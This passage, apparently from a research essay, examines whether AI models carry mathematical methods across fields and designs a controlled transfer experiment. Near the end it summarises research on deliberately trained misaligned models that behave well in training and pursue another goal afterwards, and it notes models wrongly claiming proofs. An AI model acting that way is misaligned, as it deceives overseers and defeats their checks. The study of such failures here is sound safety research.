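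By this account, Alpöge did much of the recognising by choosing the simpler setting and deciding what it should correspond to. Number theorists have also used the analogy between function fields and whole numbers for about a century, so Claude did not have to discover that the two were related. Claude did much of the adapting, and seems to have found a way to make a known method work where it had always failed. That is a considerable achievement, but it is weaker evidence than the unit distance case that a model will think of a distant method unprompted.

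There is also less evidence about who did what. It comes mainly from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude, and other mathematicians have not yet worked through the proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on a first look the proof appears to use arithmetic geometry and the full power of the Langlands program, a vast network of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. Both belong to modern number theory or border on it. So this proof, unlike the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, may owe more to combining a great many tools from one broad field than to importing a single tool from another.

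*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working guide, reduces the classical hypothesis to thirteen further statements that it does not yet prove. It also lists the published results that the Lean proof relies on, which should help to show where the parts of the proof came from. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

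### Selection and missing controls

A result can be correct and important without involving transfer. If an AI system found a faster algorithm for a standard computer science problem, for example, that would be a discovery wherever the method came from. To count it as transfer, someone would have to trace its main steps to another field, as Alon and colleagues did for the unit distance proof.

In that case, the model learned the method from the literature of algebraic number theory, and the new fact is about the geometry of points on a plane. The model could not have recalled the disproof, since experts who searched for earlier work found only its ingredients. Luck may have helped the model choose a promising direction, but it cannot explain a valid proof several pages long.

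It is unclear why the model tried number fields. It may have derived the connection from what it knew about each subject, or it may have repeated a method from its training, which could have included hundreds of examples in which number theory solves a problem about points and distances. OpenAI's announcement describes the model as general-purpose and does not list its training data. A control model trained without those examples, but with the same algebra and geometry, could distinguish between the two explanations, though nobody is likely to train one at that scale.

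OpenAI's announcement also does not give the size of the collection of Erdős problems, or how many of them the model failed to solve. The company later measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing. But it chose that problem because a model had already solved it, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the list. Daniel Litt, another contributor to the remarks, observes that the best autonomous work by AI has come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Wood adds that published successes leave out the times a model wrongly claimed to have a proof.

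Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that, until the autumn of 2026, AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from Erdős's problems. Many of these are short, precise questions that a newcomer can understand without learning a large theory first. A model that has broad knowledge and can keep trying for a long time may be unusually well suited to them, so its record there could overstate how well it carries techniques into other areas.

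The Riemann hypothesis partly answers this objection. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who argues that one could earlier have suspected AI of solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, so nobody chose it after the fact. But we still don't know how many approaches failed, or how many other famous problems people have attacked with the same models. The amount of human help also differs greatly between cases. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

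One sound case is enough to show that such transfer happens, but an overseer also needs to know how often it fails. Suppose a model applies borrowed methods to 1,000 open problems in mathematics, produces a persuasive answer to each, and gets ten right. Checking removes the 990 wrong answers, so the public sees only ten discoveries. If the model applied borrowed methods to 1,000 questions about wars or new chemicals with the same success rate, all 1,000 answers would look equally good, and an overseer who trusted the model because of its mathematics would be wrong 99 times in 100. A laboratory could supply the missing success rate for mathematics by publishing its list of problems before it starts and reporting every attempt afterwards.

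## How a complete laboratory demonstration could be built

Most parts of a convincing demonstration already exist, but in separate studies. Sun and colleagues checked that a model could not already solve a kind of puzzle before they taught it how, Ji and colleagues built invented worlds with matching controls, and Gick and Holyoak compared people who had a hint with people who had none. These parts could be combined in a single experiment, which nobody seems to have run.

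A simple technique, far too easy for a test of a current model, shows how it would work. A lamp on a factory machine flashes in a pattern that repeats every 10 seconds, but an observer can look only at fixed intervals. Someone who looks every 4 seconds sees the pattern repeat after 20 seconds, because 20 is the first number that both 4 and 10 divide. Someone who looks every 9 seconds sees it repeat after 90. Both figures are wrong, but their highest common factor is right:

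true cycle = highest common factor of 20 and 90 = 10

The technique is to choose two intervals with no common factor, find the apparent cycle for each, and take the highest common factor of the results.

### Choosing and teaching the technique

The experimenter first has to show that the model cannot use the technique. If the model fails N independent attempts in a row, its true success rate is probably below 3/N. After 128 failures, the rate could still be as high as 2.3%, and after 3,000 failures, as high as 0.1%. The attempts should cover many problems. Someone should also read them, because a model that knows the technique can still fail through bad arithmetic.

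*Artifact Distillation* (2026) illustrates that a written procedure can fail to help a model that already takes the step it teaches. The study gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, procedures from the larger Claude Opus 4.5. On spatial puzzles, Haiku traced each region's boundary in 46% of its answers with the procedures, up from 23% without them, and the procedures closed half the gap between the two models. On a word puzzle, Haiku already made the check recommended in its favourite procedure in 87% of its unaided answers, and the procedures closed none of the gap.

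The experimenter then teaches the technique using only lamps. Since the model starts with no successes, the training would begin with worked solutions or partial credit. None of the examples should mention that the method works on anything else.

The comparison copy needs training too. It could practise on the same lamps, with examples of the same number and length, but answer questions that need a different method, such as finding a lamp's average brightness. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses an even closer match for reinforcement learning. Two copies of a model play a simple button game and receive the same rewards in the same order, but the rewards depend on only one copy's answers. Rewards unrelated to its answers might damage the other copy, so the study also includes reference copies with no reward learning. Comparing the first two copies with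 these shows whether a difference between them is a gain in one or a loss in the other. A test of transfer needs a third copy with no additional training for the same reason, as the harm done by Schröder's control showed.

### Building the two worlds

In the target world, an invented moss changes colour in a 10-day cycle. The model can set a microscope to take a picture every 4, 6, 8 or 9 days, and it must give a rule that predicts the colour on any future day. The experimenter drew the cycle's length at random, so no training text contains it.

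For more complicated worlds, it is harder to be sure that the law is new. Ji and colleagues compared the equations of their transfer worlds with 300 named laws and discarded any that matched. Only about one in 20,000 candidates from two of their generators did. They also checked that every world was solvable within the model's budget. The equivalent check for the moss would be a short script that applies the technique to the available pictures and finds the cycle. If the script can't find it, a model's failure to do so is not evidence about the model's ability.

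The training should also leave out close relatives of the target. Chandra and colleagues tested advice from nine earlier worlds on an invented world called hubble. They excluded another world, ether, because its law had the same structure as hubble's. Similarly, the lamp training in the moss experiment should leave out plants and anything else that changes over days.

The control world has the same moss, microscope and question, but the colour depends on a hidden store of water that slowly runs down, so the lamp technique is no use there. Untrained copies should solve the two worlds about equally often.

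### Leaving out the hint

The prompt describes the moss and the microscope but does not mention lamps, cycles or earlier practice. If the trained copy fails, it may never have thought of the technique, or it may have been unable to adapt it. To tell these apart, the experimenter gives some fresh copies a general hint that something they have practised may help, and tells others which technique to use.

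A hint does not always help. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) describes an experiment by Novick and Holyoak (1991) in which people often failed to transfer a mathematical procedure even after explicit hints about which numbers corresponded. Those who failed knew which earlier problem to use but could not adapt its solution.

Suppose the trained copy solves 12% of target worlds with no hint, 14% with the general hint and 40% when told the technique. This would suggest that it can adapt the method but cannot pick it out from everything else it knows. However, naming the technique also reveals that the moss has a cycle, which is half the discovery. The untrained copies should therefore get the same hint, with an explanation of the technique, to show how much the hint helps a model that has never practised it.

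A model can also draw analogies too readily. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) used two stories and two business problems. Each story was a guide to one problem and a decoy for the other. GPT-4, now long out of date, almost never missed a relevant story but often applied the wrong one, while the 199 business students showed the opposite pattern. A model with GPT-4's tendency would look for a cycle in the control world too and do worse there than an untrained copy, which would inflate the transfer effect.

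### Checking that the technique produced the answer

Some copies will find the moss's cycle by luck or by another method, so neither a correct answer nor an explanation is enough to show that a copy used the technique. One student in Gick and Holyoak's study said he had solved the tumour problem by remembering an advertisement about mending a light bulb's filament with lasers from several angles. When the experimenter asked about the story of the general, the student could also match the fortress to the tumour and the army to the rays. The researchers could not tell which analogy had come first or, more generally, whether students used such correspondences to find the solution or only to justify it afterwards.

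A model's choice of experiments is better evidence, because it makes that choice before it has the answer. A copy that uses the lamp technique should set the microscope to two intervals with no common factor. Only two of the six possible pairs qualify (4 and 9, and 8 and 9), so a random choice would qualify a third of the time. The trained copy should choose these pairs much more often than that, and more often than the untrained copy.

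A program can sometimes check the steps when the model has to write them out. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* turns each written solution to an arithmetic problem into a diagram of which quantity depends on which. It counts a solution as correct only if every step and the final number match the key. This works for problems with a single correct route, but an open investigation usually has several. Switching off the parts of the network that the model uses for lamps would be a further check.

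### How many runs the test needs

The experiment has four cells: the trained and untrained copies, each in the target world and the control world. Suppose the success rate is 10% in three cells and 30% for the trained copy in the target world. The transfer effect D is then 20 points. The number of independent runs needed in each cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r1(1 − r1) + r0(1 − r0) + c1(1 − c1) + c0(1 − c0)] ÷ D²

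The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). Each term in square brackets measures how much the result of a single run in that cell varies. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09) ÷ 0.04 = 94.1

So the test needs about 95 runs per cell, or 380 in all. The next table shows how the number changes with the design.

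| Design | Target world: trained, comparison | Control world: trained, comparison | Effect | Runs per cell | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target world only | 30%, 10% | None | 20 points | 59 | 118 |
| No gain in the control world | 30%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 20 points | 95 | 380 |
| Some gain in the control world | 30%, 10% | 20%, 10% | 10 points | 432 | 1,728 |
| Comparison copy learns a technique for the control world | 30%, 10% | 10%, 30% | 40 points | 30 | 120 |

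Statisticians call a quantity like D an interaction. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, which here is the average gain over both worlds. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it as reliably takes 16 times as many runs. A study with enough runs to show that training helps on average may therefore have far too few to show transfer. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* asks medical researchers to base a trial's size on whether they want to detect an interaction.

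The last row of the table shows a way to use fewer runs. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* separates interactions in which an effect shrinks or disappears from those in which it reverses. If the comparison copy learns a method for finding hidden stores, each copy should do better than the other in the world that suits its technique, which doubles the interaction effect. The experimenter then has to find two techniques that the model lacks. The overall effect could also come from only one of them, so the result for each world still matters.

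With 35 runs per cell, about as many as Ji and colleagues had, a test would detect a true effect of 20 points only 40% of the time. An estimate would have to reach about 23 points to be statistically significant, so every significant result would exaggerate that effect. The true effect would have to be about 34 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Ji and colleagues estimated an effect of 8.6 points. If the true effect is that size and the cells are independent, confirming it would take about 290 studies.

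The researchers also have to test the difference between the gains in the target and control worlds directly. Finding a significant gain only in the target world is not enough to show that the technique transferred, because a study of a few dozen runs could easily miss a real gain in the control world.

Repeated attempts at the same world are not always independent. If their correlation is 0.5, five attempts provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, so it takes 57 worlds with five attempts each to match 95 independent runs. Training results also vary with the random settings, so the experiment needs several trained copies. In the later rounds of Schröder's experiment, the records showed which attempts had passed but not which task each belonged to, so the planned tests were impossible.

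Those rounds also show that a test can be too small to detect continued transfer. In the first round, Schröder's model gained only a tenth to a fifth as much on the independent examination as on new tasks of the practised kind. If that ratio held, the later gains of 1.2 to 6.1 points on practice-type tasks would mean gains of 0.1 to 1.3 points on the examination. The examination could not detect gains below 2.8 points, so the results don't show whether transfer continued or stopped.

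For short answers, researchers can reduce the noise by reading the probability the model gives each possible answer, as *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* does. In the moss world, this would work for the choice of the first two intervals. It would not reduce the differences between worlds or between trained copies.

### Proving absence and measuring distance

Even 3,000 failures do not prove that a technique was absent from the training data of a model trained on the web. Inventing a technique helps, but people build new techniques from familiar parts. Every current model's training data covers highest common factors, so at most the way of using them would be new.

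Training a small model from scratch on known text removes the doubt, but the model may then know too little about the second domain to apply the technique there. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* did this with 100-million-parameter models and arithmetic problems that placed the same calculations in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. When the second setting made up none or only 0.1% of pretraining, later reinforcement learning failed to bring the skill across, even though half its practice problems came from that setting. When simple problems from the second setting made up 1% of pretraining, the skill carried over even to the longest problems. A model that has read nothing about moss may therefore fail because it cannot understand the question. Its training text should cover moss, microscopes and colours, but never mention cycles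 in living things.

Distance between domains is harder to define. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) offers one solution for puzzles like Sudoku on a six-by-six grid. Each puzzle world combines the basic rule that no number repeats in a row or column with two to four rules from a pool of 49. The test has four levels of novelty: a new puzzle in a familiar world, a new combination of familiar rules, a pair of rules that never appeared together in training, and a new rule made from familiar components.

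Their results differed between the levels. On new combinations, the model solved 99% of puzzles when given a description of the rules and 95% when it had to infer them from two solved examples. On new rules whose components had never appeared together, the model did worse with the description than with no information, while the examples still helped. The researchers could also vary how many training worlds contained related structure while keeping the test the same.

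The moss experiment could use a similar series of levels, from lamps with new cycle lengths, to sounds, to moss, to moss whose colour depends on both a cycle and a store of water. But Gangloff and Hůla's levels work because the researchers know everything in their model's training data. For a model trained on the web, the distance from lamps to moss depends on how often its training text compares the two. Varying one feature at a time, such as vocabulary or type of measurement, and reporting each result separately is safer than defining distance by how many examples the model needs before it can use the technique in the new domain. That measure would make it true by definition that transfer is harder over long distances.

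### Whether the result would apply to more advanced systems

The experiment would stand in for a later problem, in which a more capable system transfers methods to work that people cannot check. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research proposal from Anthropic, makes the general case for such stand-ins. Researchers would deliberately train models to show failures such as behaving well during training and pursuing a different goal afterwards, then study the causes and test remedies. They would demonstrate each component of a failure separately before combining the components.

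According to the proposal, a deliberately built example may show only that a failure is possible. The proposal suggests measuring how much unrealistic help the model needs to estimate how close the failure is to happening naturally. In a test of transfer, this help would include worked solutions and hints. A model that needs only a general hint is closer to unprompted transfer than one that has to be told the technique.

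One reader objected in the comments that experiments with any "spoonfeeding" are not very informative, since the important question is what a model does without it. This objection is serious for experiments on a model's goals, which the reader had in mind, but less so for transfer, because the experimenter teaches the technique and leaves the model to discover where it applies. Still, a success would not show that the model learns methods from ordinary text well enough to transfer them, because the experiment teaches one technique in a concentrated course, whereas ordinary training mixes thousands of methods together.

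Another objection is that the behaviour may appear only in more capable models. Every model small enough to retrain might then score zero, which would be falsely reassuring. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* gives some reason to think small models can be more informative than that. It studies an effect that experts had not expected, in which training a model on narrowly harmful examples makes it misbehave much more broadly. Earlier work had used models with 32 billion parameters. With better training data, the study reproduced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and across three model families. However, the researchers already knew what to look for, and a bad tendency may require less ability than recognising a distant analogy.

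The best reply to the objection is to measure a trend. Suppose the transfer effect rises steadily from 0 to 20 points over four model sizes. With 95 runs per cell at each size, the experiment has about a 60% chance of detecting the rise. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 150 runs per cell, or 2,400 in all. That many runs is feasible for small models and simple worlds, but expensive if each run is a long investigation.

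Measuring the steps separately could reveal progress before the final score rises. If a discovery takes four independent steps and a model gets each right half the time, it succeeds in 6% of runs. At 80% per step it succeeds in 41%, and at 90% in 66%. A sudden jump in discoveries can therefore come from steady improvement in the steps. An experimenter could see that improvement in the model's choice of intervals or its response to hints. But if every model tested always fails at one essential step, the experimenter can't use the trend to predict when a model will succeed at it.

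The test is also harder to keep constant across model sizes, because larger models are more likely to know the technique already and to find the moss's cycle without it. If the untrained copy solves 90% of target worlds, the trained copy can gain at most 10 percentage points, so the measured transfer effect will shrink however good the model is at transfer. Using a new technique and harder worlds for each size would avoid this, but then the sizes would no longer take the same test. A compromise is to give every model the same set of worlds, ranging from easy to very hard, and compare the sizes on the worlds that each model's untrained copy solves about 10% of the time.
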